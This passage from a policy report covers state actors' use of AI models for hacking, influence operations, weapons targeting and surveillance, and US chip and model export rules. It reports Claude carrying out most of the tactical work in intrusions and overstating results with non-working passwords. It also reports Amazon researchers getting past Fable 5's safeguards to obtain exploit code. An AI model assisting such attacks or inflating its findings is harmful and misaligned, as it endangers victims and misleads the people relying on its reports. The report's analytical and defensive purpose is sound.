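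Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations a second. The estimate is rough because Anthropic does not define a unit of work, and it excludes the choice of targets, which humans made.

The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a critical discovery, so the attackers had to check every result. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

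The disclosure names no victims and contains no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so outside researchers cannot use it to test the attribution. It also does not include a reply from the Chinese government. Woodward and Rogoyski cite independent analysts who noted that the tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that the coordination and volume were new.

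GTG-1002's use of ordinary tools is worrying in the case of host countries because a government could connect the same tools to an open model. On AISI's simulated company network, the open model Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released five months after it detected GTG-1002. A government can therefore probably download a model at least as good at this work as the one the group used. It would still need people to choose targets and check the results.

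Russia has no frontier developer, and its hackers have also used Claude. Anthropic describes an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group. When a security product flagged the group's malware, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Humans still made each targeting decision. Microsoft had already described how the attackers infected people's devices through hotel Wi-Fi, which supports that part of Anthropic's account.

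Google also found that many government-backed groups used AI throughout their attacks in late 2025, especially to research targets and deceive people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026). By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to industrial-scale use.

### Influence operations

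The UAE has a government AI cloud and plans for far more capacity, yet its one recorded case involves Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic links the Claude account with high confidence to UAE government officials. The operator ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and against UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan's war. The operator used a persona called Deadshot, hosted on a private platform, to give Claude the same standing instructions in hundreds of sessions. Claude was used to profile European politicians and journalists, and to write human rights reports for a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. About 300 fake social media accounts supported the campaign.

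The operator also drafted testimony for two people to give to the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony delivered at a live session of the council in its summary of trends, but says in the case study that it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its audience. Anthropic does not include a response from the UAE.

In Malaysia, the link to the government is much weaker. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters, and Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views in support of the prime minister. The company sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

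The fullest description of a government using local models for propaganda concerns China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 this user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" against dissidents, with 300 operators in one province alone. The user wrote that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open models.

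OpenAI matched some of this to public posts, including a rare hashtag, but could not confirm the use of the two models or many of the other claims. Officials writing for their superiors may also exaggerate. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes one reply to the allegations: "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned."

Few people saw the material. By the user's own count, the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments. In its case on Rybar, a Russian network, OpenAI found a clearer sign that the size of the existing audience limits such campaigns. One prompt produced seven posts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views from an account with 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 from an account with 827. Anthropic likewise found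 the widest reach where state media carried the content, as in the Central African Republic, where a Russian operation broadcast its material daily on a local radio station. More computing power therefore does little for a government without an audience, though one that already has a broadcaster may benefit from cheaper scripts.

*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, by the security company Recorded Future, documents another Russian network, which generates articles with self-hosted models instead of Western services. The full report (Recorded Future, 2025) identifies two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the network probably uses. Each has only 8 billion weights, so it can run on a single chip.

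### Weapons and targeting

There is less evidence of military use, and none of it shows a host country using a large model in its own data centre to choose targets. Anthropic reports that an actor linked to Iran used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on American warships. The material came from public sources, including transponder identifiers, websites that exposed ship movements, and photo captions that named personnel. Anthropic does not report any attack based on the handbooks.

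A Chinese researcher went further in automating the choice of targets. Anthropic linked the researcher to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for suppressing air defences. The modules ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, then assigned jamming aircraft to them. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The software also connected to a second model on an internal network, which Anthropic's ban could not affect.

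A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. They had also built simulation software that works offline. Anthropic does not say whether the group answers to any authority.

The US military reportedly also used Claude in combat, during the raid that seized Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) relays the claim from a *Wall Street Journal* report. The model's role in the raid is unclear. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for violent ends.

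### How the cases came to light

| Case | Model | Where it ran | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, phone surveillance | Unnamed local models; Claude wrote the software | On site | Anthropic's records |
| Iran, Arman | Claude | Developer's service | Anthropic's records |
| China, GTG-1002 | Claude | Developer's service | Anthropic's records |
| Russia, espionage | Claude | Developer's service | Anthropic's records, partly supported by Microsoft |
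| UAE, influence | Claude | Developer's service | Anthropic's records |
| China, "cyber special operations" | DeepSeek and Qwen, according to the user | Local machines | OpenAI's records and public posts |
| China, air-defence suppression | Claude and an unnamed model | Developer's service and an internal network | Anthropic's records |
| Russia, CopyCop | Llama 3 | Self-hosted | Recorded Future's research |

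Four of these cases involved local models, and in three of them investigators learned about the local model only because someone also used an American service. If the Malian consultant had written the software with an open model, or the Chinese official had polished the reports with one, neither company would have had a record of it.

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year attackers would run models locally and outsiders would no longer be able to observe them. Even now, developers see only part of an operation that uses several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that investigators get "just a glimpse" of such operations. Bans may make this worse. Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that some actors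 had moved to open models after the company's safeguards hindered them.

The record is therefore biased towards governments that use American services. If a host country misuses an open-weight model in its own data centre, no foreign developer has a record of it, and this is the kind of misuse that most worries people about host countries.

One known case does not show that such misuse is common. Suppose, for illustration, that each government with a hidden system had a one-in-ten chance of exposure by now. The chance of exactly one public case would be 27% if twenty governments had such a system and 18% if only two did, so one known case would be very weak evidence for either number. If the chance of exposure were one in two, twenty hidden systems would almost certainly have produced more than one public case, and the lack of others would be good evidence that hidden systems are rare.

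The chance of exposure is unknown, but it is not zero. A tip from the group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic. Press reports led Microsoft to withdraw services from an Israeli military unit. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories found a surveillance company's brochure in leaked files from Colombia's military. Staff at a ministry or a phone company could leak evidence of a local model in the same way.

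The list of recorded cases may also be short for innocent reasons. Governments may find closed models better and easier to use, as the UAE's operator apparently did, or they may be satisfied with older software. Many may be using their chips for hospitals and tax offices. If the lack of cases is treated as a sign of successful concealment, no evidence could count against the claim that governments are hiding misuse.

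### What large models add to older methods

Governments persecuted their critics with informers, phone taps and card files long before language models existed, and many now also have cameras and spyware. A sceptic can reasonably question how much a large model adds, and the recorded cases partly support that doubt. Klein said that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient, not changing whom governments target, and Anthropic found that nearly all the operators went after the same dissident and diaspora communities as before. Much of Lakana 360 also consists of older methods. An intelligence service can intercept calls, track phones and search a population register without a large language model.

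But older tools collect far more than anyone can read, and large models make the most difference in reading it. Assuming 50 tokens per tweet, one person would need about ten working weeks to read the Iranian unit's 155,216 tweets, while the eight-chip server in LMSYS's test could read them in two and a half minutes. A keyword search is just as quick, but it cannot summarise what a person believes or explain how two people know each other.

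Models also reduce the need for human translators. One Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to process messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and to identify people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote messages to them in the local dialect and translated their replies as they arrived. Previously, this would have required an Arabic speaker the security service trusted, and few such people are available.

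The savings have limits. China's "cyber special operations" still employed hundreds of people, even with help from local models. A model's dossiers may also contain invented findings like those GTG-1002's operators had to remove.

Claude may have saved Mali more on engineers than on analysts. With it, one consultant in Bamako could build Lakana 360. Previously, a government without its own software industry would have had to buy such a system from a foreign company, which could refuse the sale, need an export licence or leak its brochures.

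## US chip export rules, and whether they reach a government's own use

American rules on chip exports depend mainly on where a chip goes and where its user has its headquarters. A Gulf ministry that reads its citizens' messages on lawfully bought chips breaks none of these rules unless the licence for the chips forbids it. Since July 2026, government agencies in the United Arab Emirates have not needed a licence. A rule of November 2026 extended the controls to chips that customers rent over a network, but it targets companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It does little to limit how other governments use their own machines.

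### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Before shipping a chip, the seller has to check how powerful it is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what. Any of these can make a licence necessary. Nvidia can send H100s to a British company in London without a licence, but needs one to send them to Riyadh or to a Chinese company's London office.

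The rules still apply after the first sale. Sending a chip to a third country can require a new licence, as can transferring it to another user or changing its use within the same country. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but the rules cover them because the factories depend on American technology.

BIS reviews applications with other departments, including State and Defense. Depending on the rule, officials presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case, and they can attach conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s, to each of two companies, G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

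US officials could use licence conditions to limit a foreign government's domestic surveillance. Since 2020 BIS has considered human rights when reviewing almost any application, so it could refuse to license sales to an interior ministry or restrict what the ministry does with the chips, but it doesn't have to do either. American law also keeps licences confidential, so outsiders usually can't find out whether any contain such a limit.

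### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The first controls, in October 2022, covered exports to China of chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with chips such as the H800, which had slower connections and needed no licence. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection-speed test and extended the controls to more than 40 other countries. BIS says both sets of rules are meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips critical for military advantage.

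The 2023 rules were the first to affect many host countries directly. BIS chose the countries from three existing lists: Country Group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (American arms embargoes). All six Gulf monarchies were in D:4 at the time, so AI chip exports to them required a licence because of a list drawn up to control missile parts. The rules also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it operated. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to Wise (2026), *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

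BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, issued in autumn 2024, let BIS approve trusted data centres in these countries in advance, so that suppliers could ship chips to them without a separate licence each time. To get approval, an operator had to give American officials details of its security and customers, and allow the officials to visit. They might therefore have learned of a secret police force that rented chips from such an operator. A ministry with its own data centre could avoid this scrutiny by buying chips under ordinary licences.

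In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under an arms embargo could buy practically none. Nearly everyone else, including the Gulf states, India, Malaysia and Brazil, was in the middle tier, which limited each country to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. A government that gave Washington assurances about security and export controls could double its limit. Companies with special approval could install up to 320,000 more H100s.

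The AI Diffusion Rule was the only American rule to limit a country's computing power regardless of who used it, so it came closest to addressing misuse by host countries. It would still have allowed a great deal of surveillance, because orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the limit. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open weights, which a host government is most likely to use.

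The next table compares the thresholds in the Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule with the earlier estimate that 180 H100s could process 7,500 words a day for each of ten million people.

| Provision | Threshold (TPP) | H100s | People whose messages they could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule, rented chips | 12 million per data centre | 760 | 42 million |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders | 26.9 million per buyer a year | 1,700 | 94 million |
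| Diffusion Rule, country limit | 790 million | 50,000 | 2.8 billion |

The country limit would have mattered more for heavier uses, since the earlier estimate went as high as about 38,500 H100s, most of a country's allowance.

BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes protests at the time from industry and American allies and partners.

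### Looser rules for China and the UAE

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials used to refuse such sales by default, but now decide case by case. The exporter must show that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips and that the volume sold to China is no more than half the volume sold to American customers. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Because memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text, the two limits together are a better test of a chip's value for inference than TPP alone.

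The January policy does not apply to sales to host countries, but it weakens the argument that H200s should be withheld from them to prevent diversion to China. A chip diverted from Riyadh to Shenzhen may be one that a Chinese company could have bought under licence anyway.

The change for the UAE matters much more for misuse by host governments. In July 2026 BIS (2026) moved the country from Country Group D:4 to A:5, which includes NATO members and other allies. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains that chip sellers still need a licence unless the user is on a list of approved recipients. But that list includes the UAE's government agencies, including its defence ministry and armed forces. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) adds that the list excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors.

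G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also on the list, but their approval lapses in April 2027 unless they become American companies. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, the exemption applies only if everyone who uses the chips is an approved recipient. G42 therefore can't use the exemption to buy chips for a Chinese customer.

The public argument over the change was about China and conflicts of interest. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States as reasons for the change. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology might reach China, and that the Emirati royal behind G42 had bought a large stake in a Trump family crypto company. Neither side in Freifeld's account mentions what the UAE's own security agencies might do with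 the chips.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips it was not allowed to buy. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules do not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

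BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap. Its new section 744.24 is an end-use control, which means that whether a seller needs a licence depends on what the chips will do and for whom. A seller needs one if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to organisations with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. D:5 covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iran, Libya and Sudan (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Officials decide licence applications case by case.

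A significant volume is anything over 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The rule adds together a customer's chips across an operator's "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by spreading the chips over several of these sites. The rule also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

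The owner or operator of a data centre also needs a licence if the data centre takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold after its chips arrive, even if somebody else imported them. A data centre that was already serving such a customer has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

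BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. However, a data centre may be able to switch the same chips from recommendations to a language model within a day, so somebody would have to check that the customer keeps to the exempt use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls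 against governments that tolerate evasion.

BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule at the same time. On paper, that rule had replaced the 2023 list of countries with a worldwide licence requirement, so BIS restored the older requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are in D:4, so chip exports to them need licences. The UAE is the exception because of the July change, and the summary of the November rule does not mention it. India is outside all three groups and is not one of the five added countries.

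Mali's phone surveillance system is the clearest recorded case of a host government using local models for repression. Mali was not in any of the three groups in 2025 either. Unless BIS has added it since, a seller could ship H100s there without a licence, as long as neither the buyer nor the intended use triggered a separate restriction.

The November rule makes it harder for a country to avoid these controls by designing its own chips and ordering them from a foreign factory. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and designers in countries that need a licence now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

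The reasons BIS gives for the rule overlap with the concern about host countries. BIS wants to stop certain foreign actors from training or running models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". It is unusually explicit about inference, since most earlier debate was about training. But BIS does not mention surveillance of a government's own people in the same passage, and section 744.24 covers only customers from D:5 countries and Macau.

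### The rule applied to three users

The rule was written for cases such as a Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian data centre. The supplier needs a licence to ship the chips to Malaysia, and the Chinese customer's use of more than 12 million TPP is a second reason to seek one. If an American cloud company runs the data centre, it may not need a licence for the shipment, but section 744.24 still applies. If the chips are already in Malaysia, the operator needs a licence before it rents them to the Chinese company, because the 90-day period covers only data centres that were serving such customers when BIS published the rule.

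The company might instead rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators. Each data centre would then be below the threshold, and the rule adds sites together only if they are linked. BIS could still treat the arrangement as evasion. Splitting the chips would make it hard to train a large model but would barely affect inference.

A Saudi ministry could download Kimi K3 and run it on 760 licensed H100s. Its chip supplier would need the licence because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4. Section 744.24 would not apply, since the ministry's headquarters are in Riyadh, and the ministry would need no American permission to download a Chinese company's open weights. If it used the model to look for dissidents in people's messages, that would break the chip rules only if it breached the terms of the licence.

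Whether US export rules reach a government's own use of chips depends on how the licence describes the user and the use. If BIS licensed the chips for Humain's commercial cloud and the interior ministry takes them over, the change of user may require another licence. If BIS licensed them to the ministry for "government services", the ministry could argue that police work is a government service. A condition that expressly ruled out mass surveillance would clearly prohibit that use, though it might not prevent it in practice.

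An approved agency in Abu Dhabi would not have an individual licence, so BIS could not set conditions in one. General prohibitions still apply, including those on using American goods to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but they do not cover reading citizens' emails.

The same Saudi ministry could also buy Huawei's Ascend chips. No American supplier would be involved, so the United States would have no licence to refuse or attach conditions to. BIS does claim some authority over these chips, and in May 2025 it warned that Huawei had probably produced several Ascend models in breach of American rules and that anyone using them risked penalties. A ministry that buys nothing from the United States has little reason to fear those penalties, though one that also wants Nvidia chips may be more careful about using Ascend chips.

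Chinese chips are good enough for this kind of work. Huawei engineers reported in 2025 that, running DeepSeek-R1, each Ascend 910C in one of the company's large systems could read 6,688 tokens a second and write 1,943. LMSYS's results for an H100 work out at about 6,500 and 2,800. At those speeds, the ministry would need about 180 of either chip to read the messages of ten million people.

In all three cases, the November rule depends on the customer's nationality and the risk of diversion. It reaches some governments' own use. An Iranian or Sudanese ministry also has its headquarters in a D:5 country, so it cannot rent more than 760 H100s' worth of computing power abroad unless the supplier or operator gets a licence. For other host governments, American officials can limit domestic misuse only through individual licences, and only where the rules require them.

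### Diversion and enforcement

Most of the evidence on how well the rules work is about chips reaching China. Apart from the estimate of more than 100,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and the Supermicro prosecution, the best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Stan reports that American officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson puts its reported deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no sign of diversion.

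Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE costs about $30,000 per H100 equivalent, including its buildings. At that price, $12 billion would buy the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, well over the 253,000 that Stargate UAE's first two buildings should hold. If the authorities have trouble tracing that many chips, they have little chance of finding out how a ministry is using a few hundred.

BIS has few people for this work. Grunewald and Fist, who made the smuggling estimate, noted in 2025 that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The November rule adds licence requirements for four Southeast Asian countries and requires sellers and data centres everywhere to investigate who owns their customers. BIS did not write the rule, which its press release credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign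 Relations who had never seen this before.

The ownership rules also leave a gap. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence for many American goods, and in September 2025 BIS applied the same restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended that change in November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The headquarters test already covers Chinese subsidiaries that buy advanced chips. But if BIS listed a surveillance company in a host country outside the D groups, the company might still be able to buy chips through a subsidiary.

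BIS has used the Entity List against domestic repression. It listed police agencies in Xinjiang in 2019 over the treatment of Uyghurs, and Myanmar's defence and home affairs ministries in 2021 after the military coup. It could also list a ministry that used AI to hunt dissidents. A listing makes it harder for the ministry to buy more chips and spare parts, but doesn't stop it from using the chips it already has. BIS would also need evidence, which is hard to get when a ministry runs its models locally.

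### Three objections to chip controls

Nvidia has long argued that strict controls drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. There are signs that host countries would consider switching. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within days.

Supporters of controls reply that China has too few chips to take over the market. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026. A country that wants a site the size of Stargate UAE could hardly get the chips from Huawei, so the controls still give Washington leverage over very large data centres. The shortage hardly matters for surveillance, because one-thousandth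 of Huawei's planned output, or 600 chips, would be enough to read the messages of more than 30 million people.

Selling American chips can also give Washington more influence than refusing to sell them, because a government that runs Nvidia chips will eventually want newer ones, and American companies may be operating its data centre. But that influence reduces misuse only if American officials use it for that purpose. They gave up one of the simplest ways to do so when they exempted the UAE's agencies from licence requirements.

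Another difficulty, raised by Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, is that computing power is general-purpose, so nobody can tie a given amount of it to one military use. Export controls work more easily on something like a missile guidance unit, which has few peaceful uses. The usual answer is to restrict the customer instead. That makes some sense for China, because Washington regards the whole country as a military rival and accepts that Chinese banks and hospitals will also get fewer chips. In a host country that the United States treats as a partner, a hospital and the secret police may belong to the same government and share a data centre. A rule based on the customer's nationality can't then block chips for the secret police without also blocking them for the hospital.

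*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that thresholds based on computing power target the wrong systems, because states can build dangerous military tools from smaller, specialised models and widely available hardware. Much of the recorded misuse supports this. Lakana 360 could probably write its dossiers on a single server, and the Russian network CopyCop used models small enough to run on one chip.

Hacking is the best case for limiting a government's chips. In AISI's tests, large general models with big computing budgets broke into networks that weaker models could not, so limiting chips could reduce how many difficult targets a government can attack. But 760 H100s are enough for about 250 attempts a day with Kimi K3 on a small company network. A licensing threshold low enough to prevent that would also cover the computers of many universities and ordinary businesses, and it would still miss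 CopyCop's single chip.

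## The 2026 order that cut off foreign access to two models, and what such orders cannot reach

In June 2026 the US government ordered an American developer to stop giving foreigners its two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. Washington can therefore cut off a closed model quickly, as long as the developer runs it. The order did not affect open-weight models, and according to the developer, one of those could do the same hacking task that had alarmed officials. A host government that wants to misuse AI at home can avoid such orders by downloading an open-weight model.

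### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

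Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

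Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

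The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic calls it routine defensive work and says that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own, much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, part of an open-weight series. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

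There may have been other reasons for the order. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials were worried because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Relations between Anthropic and the government were also bad. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

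On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, though Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department withdrew the whole order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

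### The executive order on review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary procedure for giving the government early access to some models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web.

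After the Anthropic letter, the procedure looked less voluntary. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure. At least one other developer had already cooperated, announcing on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

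The review does little to prevent repression because it measures only hacking ability. A model can be good at reading people's messages without being unusually good at breaking into networks.

### Running a model as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model.

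*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions that the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

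Both provisions apply only if something is exported, and it isn't obvious that anything is. When someone in Paris types a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers what the government might have been trying to control. Weights are the easiest case, because whoever has them has the technology. But a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees and none of its customers. The government could also argue that certain answers, such as attack code, are controlled technical information. That would justify blocking those answers, but the letter covered all foreign use, which the argument would justify only if the filters didn't work.

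Under American law, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California has exported it to the engineer's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question is this kind of disclosure, since the user never sees the weights, design or source code. BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as an export.

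The government's best reply is that a user can copy some of a model's abilities without ever seeing its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. But the rules expressly allow companies to give foreigners in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. So the mere possibility of copying has not been enough to restrict access in the past.

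Mayer Brown adds that the order departs from BIS's earlier opinions on remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The firm also found no precedent for using a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreigner in the world.

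Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence and the criteria he would use in future. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later said no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the order.

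BIS took a safer legal route in its November rule on rented chips by attaching the licence to the chips that a data centre imports. The legal doubts would also be weaker if a developer installed a closed model in a foreign data centre, because the weights would physically leave the country.

### What the order did in practice

The order cut off access within hours. Chip controls work far more slowly, because a ministry that loses its chip supplier can still use the chips it bought, while one that loses access to a model served over a network has no copy to run. The order also cut off access to Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, where Anthropic had to restore it separately.

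The order was also very imprecise. Everyone lost access to Fable 5, including American customers and companies and government users in allied countries. Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5 only for defensive work, so losing it hurt defenders. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use the earlier Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Mythos 5 returned in late June, but only for organisations in the United States.

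Some of this damage was avoidable. BIS could send a developer a letter naming one foreign ministry, and the developer would only have to close that ministry's accounts. This would work well against a government that signs contracts in its own name, as Abu Dhabi does with OpenAI, but badly against one that uses a contractor or a false identity. Mali's intelligence service got its surveillance system through a single consultant's account, which would not have appeared on any list of government customers.

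An access order stops a government from asking a closed model for more help, but it doesn't disable software the model has already written, such as the Malian system.

Developers can close accounts without any order, and they often do. An order lets the government overrule a developer that would rather keep the customer. The American government has not used this power against a partner's domestic surveillance, and the June letter did not mention such surveillance. The letter also left Haiku, Sonnet and Opus available to foreigners, so none of the surveillance operations in Anthropic's report would have lost access to its model.

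### Closed models hosted inside the country

A government worried about losing access may ask the developer to install a closed model in a local data centre. The effect of an access order would then depend on who runs the machines and on the contract's terms for the weights.

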